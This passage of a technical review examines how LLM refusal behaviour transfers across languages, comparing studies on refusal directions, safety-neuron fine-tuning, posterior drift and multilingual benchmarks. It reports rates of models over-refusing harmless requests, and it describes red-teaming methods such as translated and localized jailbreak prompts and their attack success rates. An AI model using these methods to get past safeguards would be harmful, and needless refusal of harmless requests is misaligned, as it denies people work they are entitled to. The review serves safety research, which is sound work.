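In IRM's terms, the two languages share a representation, but the best classifier on it differs between them. If each language has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, half of the English prompts that score 2.5 are harmful, compared with 99% of the Swahili ones. The score therefore fails the IRM test, even though it is equally informative in both languages.

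The remedy is to add a correction bₑ to the score s(x), with bₑ equal to 0 for English and 1.5 for Swahili. The corrected score passes the IRM test. If the training data include Swahili, ordinary training can learn this correction just as well as IRM can, because a model's activations also encode the language of the prompt. If the data don't include Swahili, neither method can learn the correction. IRM would have an advantage only if it led the model to use features whose scores shift less in languages absent from training.

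A uniform shift cannot explain all the results, because it should make models refuse fewer harmless requests. In these models, the refusal rate for such requests rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones. Yoruba accounts for part of the rise. Some of it may also come from the automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, which misclassified other responses as refusals more often than it missed real refusals.

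If thresholds are the main problem, a few examples in the target language should largely solve it. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages and used its output to steer the model towards refusing or answering. In one version they also gave the classifier 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

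| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With target-language examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma improved a good deal without any examples in the target language, as the pretraining view predicts. Llama got worse until the researchers added such examples.

The remaining failures had different causes in Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, 94% were harmful prompts that the classifier labelled harmless, so a better threshold or classifier might fix most of them. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the model did not refuse even though the classifier labelled them harmful. For Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful prompts, but in 52.1% of all cases it caught the prompt and Qwen still did not refuse. A new threshold cannot fix these failures, because the link between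 the classifier's score and Qwen's response is weak.

### The evidence from four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA, starts from an English set of questions that a model should not answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these questions and then wrote localized versions. For each language, the researchers computed a direction rₑ from harmless to harmful prompts and compared it with the English direction r₀:

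retained component = 100% × (r₀·rₑ) / (r₀·r₀).

The table shows the results for translated prompts, in percent. A value of 100% means that the shift from harmless to harmful prompts in that language is as large along the English direction as it is in English.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
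| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Swahili in Llama was the only case with a substantial link to English. Translated and localized prompts had almost the same direction within each language, so local content does not explain why the other links were weak.

The choice of models and languages doesn't explain the disagreement either, since both studies tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen and included Swahili and Amharic. The remaining differences are in the measures, and the most important is probably the choice of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless instructions in every language. Oppong and colleagues used unrelated datasets: a prompt-safety collection for English, a corpus of parallel sentences for Twi, and general instruction data for the other three. Each of their directions therefore combines harm with every other difference between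 the harmful and harmless sets, such as topic, length and form.

This alone could produce very low figures. Suppose that harm adds the same vector, of length 1, in English and Twi, and that the mismatch between datasets adds a different vector, of length 3, in each language. If all three vectors are perpendicular, then r₀·rₑ = 1 and r₀·r₀ = 10, so the retained component is only 10%, even though the model represents harm identically in both languages.

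The choice of layer may also matter, but less. Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 in every model. Aziz and colleagues used the layer where the direction had the most influence on refusal, which was layer 15 in Qwen and layer 10 in Llama. Given Ivanova's results for Bashkir, the six-layer difference might be important for Llama, but a difference of one layer is unlikely to explain the result in Qwen.

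A small retained component can also separate harmful from harmless prompts fairly well. If their average scores in English differ by five standard deviations, 27% of that gap still gives an AUC of 0.83. That could reconcile the two studies for Swahili in Llama. But 5% of the gap gives an AUC of only 0.57, so the other results need a different explanation.

Oppong and colleagues tried to confirm their finding by measuring how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase. The probability averaged only about 1%, and was 0.2% for Swahili. Yet Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 22.9% of harmful Swahili requests and Llama 38.6%. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain some of the gap, but models may also have refused in words that were not on the list of standard phrases.

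The measures probably explain most of the disagreement over Swahili and Amharic. Recomputing the LoDNA directions with translated harmless prompts would be an easy way to check this. The question remains open for Twi and Hausa, because Aziz and colleagues did not test them. Native speakers who read the models' answers for Oppong and colleagues found repetition, copied prompts and replies in the wrong language, especially in Twi, so the models may not understand many of the Twi requests.

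### Training the shared neurons and pathways

Two studies tried to strengthen the parts of a model that several languages use for refusal. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for "safety neurons", neurons in the attention layers that matter more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Languages that shared more of these neurons with English tended to have a lower ASR. The researchers then fine-tuned only the English safety neurons, less than 0.6% of the model's parameters, on 802 English refusals and their translations. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, used similar data but trained "pathways", chains of connected neurons in the feed-forward layers.

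Miao and colleagues also give a short derivation of when this should work. Let g be the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the parameters that English and another language share. After one small training step with learning rate η, the loss in Bengali changes by about

−η ( g_Bengali · g_English + α ‖g_Bengali‖² ),

where α is the weight on Bengali training data. If Bengali is left out, α is zero and the loss falls only when the two gradients point broadly the same way. Using the same neurons is therefore not enough, because the two languages could still need opposite changes to them. With more training languages, the sum of their gradients takes the place of the English gradient.

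Both studies tested transfer by leaving one language out of training at a time. The table compares the resulting ASR, in percent, with that from training on every language, using MultiJail and AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful instructions. The Llama-3.1-8B figures come from Zhang and colleagues and the Gemma-2-9B figures from Miao and colleagues.

| Model and test | Language | Before training | Left out | Included |
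| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, AdvBench-x | Korean | 30.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama, AdvBench-x | Bengali | 72.9 | 12.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama, MultiJail | Korean | 30.5 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Llama, MultiJail | Bengali | 65.7 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemma, AdvBench-x | Korean | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma, AdvBench-x | Bengali | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemma, MultiJail | Korean | 10.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemma, MultiJail | Bengali | 13.0 | 7.3 | 4.1 |

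Zhang and colleagues report the Korean and Bengali baselines in two places, with the tests swapped. The table follows their main results, because a score of 65.7% is possible on MultiJail's 315 prompts but 72.9% is not. Miao and colleagues report higher baselines in their main experiment, such as 20.3% for Bengali on MultiJail, so their last two columns are only roughly comparable.

Even so, most of the benefit transferred to languages missing from training. For Bengali in Llama, training on the other languages reduced ASR about five-sixths as much as training that included Bengali. The remaining gap still matters, since ASR was 12.8% without Bengali in training and 0.6% with it, a more than twentyfold difference.

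Neither study ran the same test with ordinary fine-tuning, so these results do not show that targeting particular neurons causes the transfer. When every language was included, ordinary methods often came close to the targeted ones. Zhang and colleagues' full fine-tuning of Llama reached an average ASR of 3.8% on MultiJail, compared with 2.2% for their own method. In Miao and colleagues' tests on Gemma, their method and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, both reached 2.5%. On Qwen3-8B, however, the ASR was 24.9% with LoRA and 8.3% with their method. Targeting can also limit side effects. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning cut Gemma's score on a general-knowledge test from 79.0% to 12.9%, while the targeted method left it unchanged.

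Some of the reduction in ASR could also come from the models refusing more requests of every kind. Neither study reports over-refusal for the left-out languages. With all languages included, Miao and colleagues found that refusals of harmless requests fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen.

Results from English data alone are harder to reconcile with the pretraining view. Both groups applied their targeted methods to Gemma-2-9B with only the English examples. The average ASR on AdvBench-x fell from 3.8% to 1.2% in Miao and colleagues' experiment but rose from 7.8% to 42.9% in Zhang and colleagues'. If shared features were enough, the outcome should not depend so heavily on which weights were trained. Wu and Brandao's finding that English SFT sometimes failed to help in Italian also fits this view less well, since small models usually understand Italian fairly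 well.

### Observations that would separate the two views

The leave-one-out results fit both the pretraining view and the invariance view. Training on several languages may have discouraged the models from relying on English wording, as IRM's supporters would expect, or it may have strengthened features that Bengali already shared with the other languages. But the training data were translations of the same requests, and nothing in IRM implies that training on such data would remove cues that survive translation. The multilingual runs also had several times as many examples as the English-only ones, which could explain part of the gain whichever view is right.

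A better experiment for distinguishing the two views would start from a base model, to exclude the developer's safety data. Before any refusal training, the researchers would measure how similarly the model represents English requests and their translations in each test language. They would then train refusal on different sets of languages while keeping the number of examples fixed.

| Comparison | Pretraining view | Invariance view |
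| --- | --- | --- |
| English only or ten languages | Little difference for unseen languages that the model already represents well | Ten languages protect unseen ones better if their cues vary |
| Translated or independently written requests | Little difference | Independently written requests work better |
| English refusals, with or without extra Swahili pretraining | Extra pretraining improves refusal in Swahili | Little change if the model relies on English cues |
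| Requests that the model wrongly answers | Mostly in languages that it represents poorly | Mostly requests without the usual cues, including rephrased English ones |

Extra pretraining in Swahili would be the most informative test because it changes the model's knowledge of the language without adding any examples of refusal. If refusal in Swahili then improved, more varied safety data could not be the reason. AfriqueQwen-8B would be a convenient starting point because it has had extra pretraining on African languages but no safety tuning. Oppong and colleagues used it only for a visual comparison and sample answers.

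Such a test should count refusals and usable harmful answers separately, because extra pretraining could make both more common at first.

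## The view that what counts as harmful differs between languages

IRM and the pretraining view both assume that translating a request leaves the right response unchanged. That is plausible for requests for help with fraud, but the right response to other requests depends on local law, history or vocabulary. A recipe for home-brewed beer is harmless in Germany, but making alcohol is a crime in Kuwait. If the right response to the same content varies by place, a rule based only on content can't be correct everywhere.

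Content can be illegal without being harmful, and a developer may decide not to enforce some local laws, especially those on political speech. Developers already seem to differ on this. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) reports that Chinese models followed China's content rules more closely than other models in every respect tested. The two groups differed less on widely shared norms, such as those on illegal commerce.

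### Posterior drift

Domains can differ only in their inputs. Swahili speakers may ask more about farming and less about software than English speakers do, but the right response to any given request is the same. If x is the request and y the right response, P(x) changes between languages and P(y | x) does not. Under posterior drift, P(y | x) changes, so a model trained on examples from one language can learn the wrong response for another.

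The Polish word *Żyd* is the ordinary word for a Jew, but the related Russian word *zhid* is a slur. Suppose a model represents both words by the same internal feature, and users ask for photo captions containing one of them. In this invented example, the model should refuse 5% of the Polish requests and 90% of the Russian ones, and half of the requests are in each language.

| Rule | Errors in Polish | Errors in Russian | Average |
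| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer | 5% | 90% | 47.5% |
| Always refuse | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Answer in Polish, refuse in Russian | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |

A model given only the shared feature has to use one of the first two rules, however much data it has. IRM would discard the feature because it fails the invariance test.

Zhu and colleagues proved a lower bound on what such a model loses. Let γ be the smallest gap in probability between the best response and the next best once the language is known. Let ε be the probability that two languages, drawn at random for the same request, call for different responses. Knowing the language then lowers the error rate by at least

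γ · ε / 2.

Here γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, so the bound is 20 percentage points, and the actual gain is 40 points. If only one request in a hundred were of this kind, and the right response to all the others were equally clear, the bound would fall to 0.2 points and the gain to 0.4. The objection is therefore strongest for requests about insults, religion, politics and regulated goods, but it matters little for an average over all harmful requests.

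A better representation would record the insult as part of the Russian word's meaning, and the two words would no longer share a feature. But the brewing recipe means the same thing in German and Arabic, so the difference in law remains however well the model understands both languages.

### Global and local harms

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, separated harms that people everywhere recognize from harms that take local knowledge to recognize. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts per language and label each one "global" or "local". A question about methods of suicide is global. A local example is a question in Filipino about why the Badjao, an Indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out, should not be educated. Of the 7,419 prompts in the Aya Red-teaming dataset they produced,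 34% are local, and the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six of the languages, using SFT followed by DPO. They expanded a small sample of the prompts into a set of safety examples, which made up 15% of the training data. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after training. The first row is calculated from the reductions they report.

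| Safety examples used | Local harms | Global harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 26 | 36 |
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on only local examples cut local harms by 71.1% and global harms by 77.8%, more than any other mixture. If the two kinds of harm needed separate rules, training on one should have done little for the other. The advantage of local examples is less certain than the transfer to global harms, because after SFT alone the three mixtures were within one percentage point of each other on local harms.

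Local harms also rose in French under the mixed training, although harmful responses in French fell by 32.1% overall. GPT-4 judged the responses and may have missed some local harms. In a sample of responses from the model trained with SFT and DPO, GPT-4 rated 14.4% harmful, while native speakers rated 30.5% harmful.

A local harm doesn't necessarily involve posterior drift. The question about the Badjao is just as harmful in English, and a model that answers it needs more knowledge of the Philippines rather than a separate Filipino rule. The dataset contains only harmful prompts, with no matched requests that are harmful in one country and harmless in another. Its results therefore show that models can learn about local harms together with global ones, but not what happens when the right response differs between countries.

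Local people may still be needed to identify the harms. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews work covering 11 cultures, in which models with acceptable toxicity scores gave answers that local annotators found insensitive or harmful. Fine-tuning on those annotators' preferences substantially reduced such answers.

### Matched translated and localized prompts

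A translated request usually keeps its American or European names, while a request written by a local person differs in both language and content. To compare the two, Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp, a dataset they released in October 2026, and took the translated requests in their tests from it. They could not simply ask a language model to translate and adapt harmful requests, because a well-aligned model often refuses.

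Their method first replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled slots. One template asks for a message urging some group to join a harmful activity against some victim. A model translates the template, which is harmless by itself, and fills its slots with generic harmful terms to make harmful translated prompts, or with innocent terms to make harmless ones.

The terms in localized prompts come from a "cultural card", an automatically written list of a language's relevant groups, organizations, events and public figures. A judge model accepts a term only if it fits the slot, makes sense in the sentence and does not swap victim and perpetrator. Only 27% to 28% of the templates passed this stage. The generator may also reword the request around the local term, and a final judge checks that the result is still harmful.

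In one German example, the generic version asks for a message urging football fans to harass a referee. The localized version addresses a far-right movement and targets naturalized citizens, using a far-right insult for them. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct refused all five generic versions and complied with the localized one.

Such cases did not raise the overall rate for most models. The table shows the average ASR, in percent, across languages with both kinds of prompt. The WildGuard prompts come from a second collection of English requests, most of them deceptively framed.

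| Model | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localized | WildGuard, translated | WildGuard, localized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.2 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 13.1 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 9.3 |

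Localized prompts had a clearly lower attack success rate (ASR) for five of the seven models on HarmBench and six of the seven on WildGuard. GPT-OSS-20B's difference on HarmBench was too small to count. The lower rates may be because naming a real extremist group makes the harm more obvious.

To separate the effect of local terms from that of rewording, the researchers ran a smaller test with two models and twelve languages, keeping the rest of the wording fixed. Apertus-8B's ASR was 11.2% with generic terms and 13.1% with local ones, and Olmo's was 14.0% and 13.3%. The overall rates were similar, but the two kinds of prompt often succeeded on different requests. For one model, only 45% of the requests that succeeded in either form succeeded in both. Across the two models, about 45% of the requests that succeeded in only one form did so with local terms.

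Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that localized prompts expose failures that translated prompts do not. That is true of the translations they tested, but a second set of generic terms might also have exposed new failures. Elsewhere in the study, testing each template with only one set of terms missed roughly half of the templates that at least one set could break. Comparing two generic sets would show how much of the difference is due to local content.

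MSafeTemp also cannot measure posterior drift directly, because each prompt inherits its harm label from the English original and the judge removes harmful variants that have become harmless. Human raters endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They rejected 19% of the "harmless" labels, were unsure about 12% and skipped the rest. Some of this disagreement could reflect local views of harm, but it could equally reflect individual judgement or poor examples, since each language had only one or two raters and different prompts.

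*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varied language and setting separately. Experts wrote 670 of its harmful requests in four versions, in English or Korean and with American or Korean institutions and places. Models generally gave less harmful responses in Korean. The Korean setting partly cancelled this effect in some models but not others, so a test that only translates requests can misjudge how safe a model is with local ones. Without the deceptive wording around the requests, the benefit of Korean shrank in closed models and reversed in open ones.

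### One function with local answers

Under posterior drift, no single rule based only on language-free content can be correct in every language, but a language model receives the whole prompt, including the language it is written in. A Polish prompt is almost never also a Russian one, so a single function can answer a request in Polish and refuse the same request in Russian. As Zhu and colleagues note, one classifier can be optimal in every domain if inputs from different domains never overlap.

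The language of a prompt already influences which country's rules models apply. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models about 60 topics, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts were based on American rules, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts were based on China's. All seven models showed the same tendency. The topics were harmless, so the study does not show that models adjust refusals in this way, but it makes this plausible.

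It also shows how the guess can go wrong. Immigrants and international students often write in a language unconnected with the law that applies to them. An Arabic request for a brewing recipe could come from Kuwait, where alcohol is banned, or from Lebanon, where it is legal, and the text may not show which.

Even speakers of one language disagree about what is harmful. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label the same 1,580 English posts. The majority labels from all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between any two countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

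Pairs of countries agreed less, on average, than pairs of randomly mixed groups, which suggests that the disagreement was not only random noise. The researchers traced most of it to sarcasm and to annotators' own views on divisive topics. They also chose posts likely to contain hate speech. Hate speech is more contentious than a request for help with fraud, so refusal labels as a whole probably vary less. Still, no function of the text alone can match all five sets of labels.

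A developer can fill this gap by giving the model information about the user's setting. Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on sentences that different people had rated for sentiment on a five-point scale. Group DRO and ordinary training on the pooled data each reached 49.1% accuracy, and IRM reached 48.1%. Adding a demographic profile of the annotator to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%. The gain is surprisingly large for details such as age and region, and the profiles may have helped the model identify individual annotators. In a second test, on product ratings by reviewers absent from training, adding 20 of each reviewer's other reviews raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

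For refusal, the developer could supply the local rule. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions, with separate sets for French and Canadian French. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check a text against any rules the user provides, and the model outperformed 11 other safety classifiers on the paper's test set. If the rule is part of the input, "refuse what this rule forbids" can be the same function everywhere, and much of the posterior drift disappears. The developer must then know which rule applies, and someone must decide whether the model should follow it.

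### What an invariance penalty may erase

If the right response depends on language, a method that forces translations to receive the same score would remove useful information. In the example with the Polish and Russian words, let +1 stand for refusal and −1 for an answer. The best separate scores are −0.9 in Polish and +0.8 in Russian, with an average squared loss of 0.28. If both scores must be equal, the best score is −0.05, the loss rises to 1.00 and the error rate rises from 7.5% to 47.5%. Margin invariance, in Ahnouch and Elaachak's sense, would require equal scores if their classes treated the two requests as translations of each other.

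IRM does not necessarily erase the distinction. If the representation keeps both the word and the language, the two languages never share a feature value, so the local rule passes the IRM test. The rule "refuse if the request is in English" passes for the same reason. A developer who removes language from the representation to block that shortcut also loses the local rule.

V-REx treats the local rule differently. The Polish labels are more predictable than the Russian ones, so the best separate scores give a loss of 0.19 in Polish and 0.36 in Russian. With a large β, V-REx would make the Polish score less confident until its loss also reached 0.36, but the model would still answer in Polish and refuse in Russian.

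Where possible, balancing harmful and harmless requests within each language removes the shortcut but keeps the local rule, because the combination of word and language still predicts refusal.

The model can't learn from any of this what to do in a language left out of training. In Czech, *Žid* is an ordinary word, as in Polish, but the model could not infer that from refusal data in Polish and Russian. It would have to know it from pretraining.

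## Does training in more languages protect the languages left out?

No developer can write refusal data for every language, so refusal in most languages depends on training done in others. If one rule for refusal holds in every language, each extra training language gives the model another chance to learn it. Learning theory can estimate how many languages the model needs to learn the rule, but the estimate assumes the developer picks them at random.

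### What theory predicts

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many domains a learner must see before its model works in nearly all the others. Here the domains are languages, and errₑ(h) is the error rate of model h in language e. Dwork and colleagues make two assumptions. Among the set H of models that training could produce, at least one has an error rate of at most τ − α in every language. The training languages are independent random draws from a probability distribution P over languages. The learner succeeds if it finds a model h for which

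P( errₑ(h) > τ ) ≤ γ,

where e is a new language drawn from P. With τ = 10% and γ = 5%, the model may exceed an error rate of 10% in one language out of twenty, and in that language it may be wrong about almost everything.

The number of training languages needed depends on the domain shattering dimension of H, which is the size of the largest group of languages that H can shatter. H shatters a group if, for every subset of the group, H contains a model with an error rate below τ − α in each language of the subset and above τ in each of the group's other languages.

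H shatters English and Hindi if it contains four models: one that refuses reliably in both languages, one that does so in neither, one that does so only in English and one that does so only in Hindi. Good results in English are then no evidence about Hindi. But if every model that refuses reliably in Czech also does so in Slovak, H cannot shatter any group containing both, so the second language adds less difficulty.

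Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of domains needed grows roughly in proportion to this dimension. The dimension is at most a constant times d · log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models in H can label in every possible way. This limit is far too high to be useful for a network with billions of parameters, but the dimension is only 1 when all the domains are similar enough. So whether training in more languages protects the languages left out depends on how closely successful refusal in one language is tied to successful refusal in another, which only experiments can show.

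If a model refuses reliably in 90% of languages and fails in the other 10%, the chance that 12 randomly chosen languages include none of the failing ones is 0.9¹², or 28%. With 29 languages, the chance drops below 5%. But training selects among many models. If 1,000 of them each fail in 10% of languages, not necessarily the same ones, 94 random languages are enough to keep the chance of missing at least one of these models below 5%.

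The algorithm behind the theorem minimizes the largest loss over the training domains, as group DRO does. Worst-group training therefore has a guarantee for languages outside its groups if the training languages are a random sample.

In practice, developers choose languages such as English, Spanish or Chinese because data, translators and testers are available. Results in twelve such languages may help predict how a model will behave in Dutch, which a developer might have chosen for the same reasons, but they are of little help for Hausa. If the failures in the calculation above are all in languages with little text, a developer who adds only languages with plenty of text will never find them.

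Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asks how many examples N each domain needs when there are E training domains. The answer has the form

N ≥ A/E + B,

where A and B depend on how low the loss should be, and B also depends on how complex the models are. Suppose A is 12,000 and B is 500. A single language then needs 12,500 examples, while twelve languages need 1,500 each, or 18,000 in total. Each language needs fewer examples as others join, but never fewer than B, so a developer with a fixed budget who keeps adding languages will eventually have too little data in each.

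The formula is only a rough guide, because one step of the proof fails in general. That step assumes that one model fitted to all the domains has a training loss no higher than that of separate models fitted to each domain. Separate models always do at least as well, so the step holds only if a single model is best in every domain. Zheng also includes a term for the difference between the training domains and the new ones, which more training data does not reduce.

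### From one training language to twelve

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) varied the training languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Their dataset, RefusEU, contains DPO pairs for harmful requests in twelve European languages. Language models wrote the requests in each language from translated instructions, so they are not translations of one another.

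The researchers started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. These versions answered most harmful requests. They then trained the models with DPO on different sets of languages. The table shows the average ASR, in percent, on 1,400 test requests per language. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more text than Swahili or Yoruba.

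| Training languages | Examples | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 67.17 | 68.69 | 59.77 | 58.99 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.17 | 9.06 | 1.76 | 3.29 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 0.59 | 5.18 | 2.56 | 3.85 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.17 | 2.86 | 1.36 | 2.89 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 5.98 |

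Training on English data alone removed most harmful answers in every language. Adding five more high-resource languages then lowered the 70B model's ASR in all six lower-resource languages, although it had no training examples in them. Slovak and Slovenian account for about 70% of that improvement. Training on the lower-resource languages themselves helped more, cutting their ASR from 5.18% to 0.77%. The leave-one-out tests on safety neurons and pathways showed a similar pattern.

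The 8B model does not follow this pattern. Its ASR in the lower-resource languages was 3.29% after training in English and 5.98% after training in all twelve languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training in all twelve languages gave the lowest ASR for both models and that English-only training is not enough. Their figures support this for the 70B model but contradict it for the 8B model, where the twelve-language run had the highest overall average ASR of the four runs.

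The small model's low ASR after English-only training may partly reflect damage to its other abilities. After that training, it answered in the right language only 47.3% of the time when prompted in the six lower-resource languages, compared with 70.3% after twelve-language training. On simple harmless tasks in those languages, an automated judge gave it 1.14 out of 5 for correctness, down from 2.05 before training. The 70B model almost always answered in the right language, so its results are easier to interpret.

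Even these results are less certain than the table suggests. The twelve-language run and the run without English used the same Polish examples, yet the 70B model's ASR in Polish was 0.55% after the first and 8.25% after the second. Leaving out English alone seems unlikely to have caused so large a difference. If results can move by several points for other reasons, the drop from 9.06% to 5.18% could be partly chance. Some of the original developer's multilingual safety training may also have survived the removal of the refusal direction. If so, English data could have restored refusal in other languages without teaching it.

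RefusEU contains no harmless requests, so nothing in the training penalizes a model for refusing everything. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a published RefusEU model on MultiJail and found an average ASR of 0.0% over nine languages other than English, down from 3.3% for the Llama chat model it started from. Eight of the nine, including Swahili and Bengali, are not in RefusEU. The result could mean that refusal transfers very well to these languages or that the model refuses nearly every request, and we can't tell which without its over-refusal rate.

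In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested more language counts between two and twelve, but with a classifier that labels text as safe or harmful. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on English and Hindi, then added Arabic and Japanese, then Spanish and Chinese, and so on. The table shows the average F1 on prompts in 17 languages from two test sets. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags.

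| Training languages | Test languages not in training | CultureGuard | PolyGuardPrompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 | 79.13 | 70.71 |
| 4 | 13 | 84.30 | 78.59 |
| 6 | 11 | 84.79 | 78.66 |
| 9 | 8 | 84.95 | 79.00 |
| 12 | 5 | 85.34 | 79.04 |

Nearly all the improvement came with the third and fourth languages, Arabic and Japanese, and much of it must have been in languages outside the training set. The average includes both trained and untrained languages, so part of the gain comes from adding Arabic and Japanese to the training set. But if only the four training languages had improved on the first test set, they would have had to gain 22 points each on average, which is implausible for English and Hindi because the two-language model had already been trained on them.

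The early gain could come from having four languages instead of two, or from the particular languages added. English and Hindi belong to the same language family, while Arabic and Japanese belong to two other families and use different scripts. Each language also had its own translated copy of the data, so the four-language model was trained on about twice as many examples.

A classifier also has an easier task than a chat model, because it only has to recognize harm. Aziz and colleagues found that models often detect harm in low-resource languages but still fail to refuse. The early plateau in Joshi and colleagues' results therefore doesn't show that training in four languages is enough for refusal.

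### Sixteen languages held out of training

In the widest test of refusal itself, Neuwinger and colleagues used the MSafeTemp data to train three chat models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, then tested them in 16 other languages. The table shows the average ASR on translated requests, in percent, before and after SFT and DPO.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after |
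| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

After training, the held-out languages were at most 1.2 points worse than the trained ones. Earlier safety tuning by the chat models' developers is unlikely to explain the whole result. The researchers also trained the base version of Apertus-8B, after removing from the general instruction data any replies that open with a refusal, and its ASR averaged 1.5% over all 60 test languages. Its average in the 16 held-out languages could be at most about 5.6%, even if it gave no harmful answers in the 44 trained ones.

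The averages include some weak results. In the Apertus chat model, training lowered the ASR only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, both held-out languages. Without these two, the held-out average would be 1.4%, close to the 1.1% for trained languages. The ASR for Apertus fell much further in two low-resource languages that were in the training set, from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba and from 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili.

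The models also refused more harmless requests in some held-out languages. Llama's over-refusal rose from 0.0% to 14.8% in Irish and from 8.3% to 16.4% in Icelandic, and Apertus's rose from 3.4% to 12.3% in Basque. A lower ASR there may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse unfamiliar text. Training on a language did not always lower its ASR either, and Olmo's ASR in Amharic, a training language, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps Olmo's comprehension of Amharic was at first too poor for it to give harmful answers and improved with the new data, but Neuwinger and colleagues did not test this.

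These results show that refusal training in 44 languages can protect many others. The researchers never varied the number of training languages, so fewer might be enough.

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) trains another safety classifier, built on the multilingual encoder XLM-R, on only 13 languages. To choose them, Bansal and Mishra translated MultiJail into 100 languages, averaged the encoder's representations for each language, and used the averages to sort the languages into eight clusters. They then picked one or two high-resource languages from each cluster. This was a deliberate attempt at diversity, whereas training languages are usually chosen by how much data is available.

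The classifier is described as supporting 100 languages, the number in XLM-R's pretraining data, but the main test of transfer to low-resource languages covers 11. The larger version's average F1 on six test sets was 86.3 in English and 84.7 in those 11 languages. Some of the test sets, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a classifier could score well by flagging everything. On Aegis, which contains both safe and unsafe examples, the gap was wider, with an F1 of 85.2 in English and an average of 81.3 in the 11 languages. These results do not show that using clusters to choose the 13 training languages helped, because there was no comparison with 13 languages chosen another way.

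### Kinship or pretraining coverage

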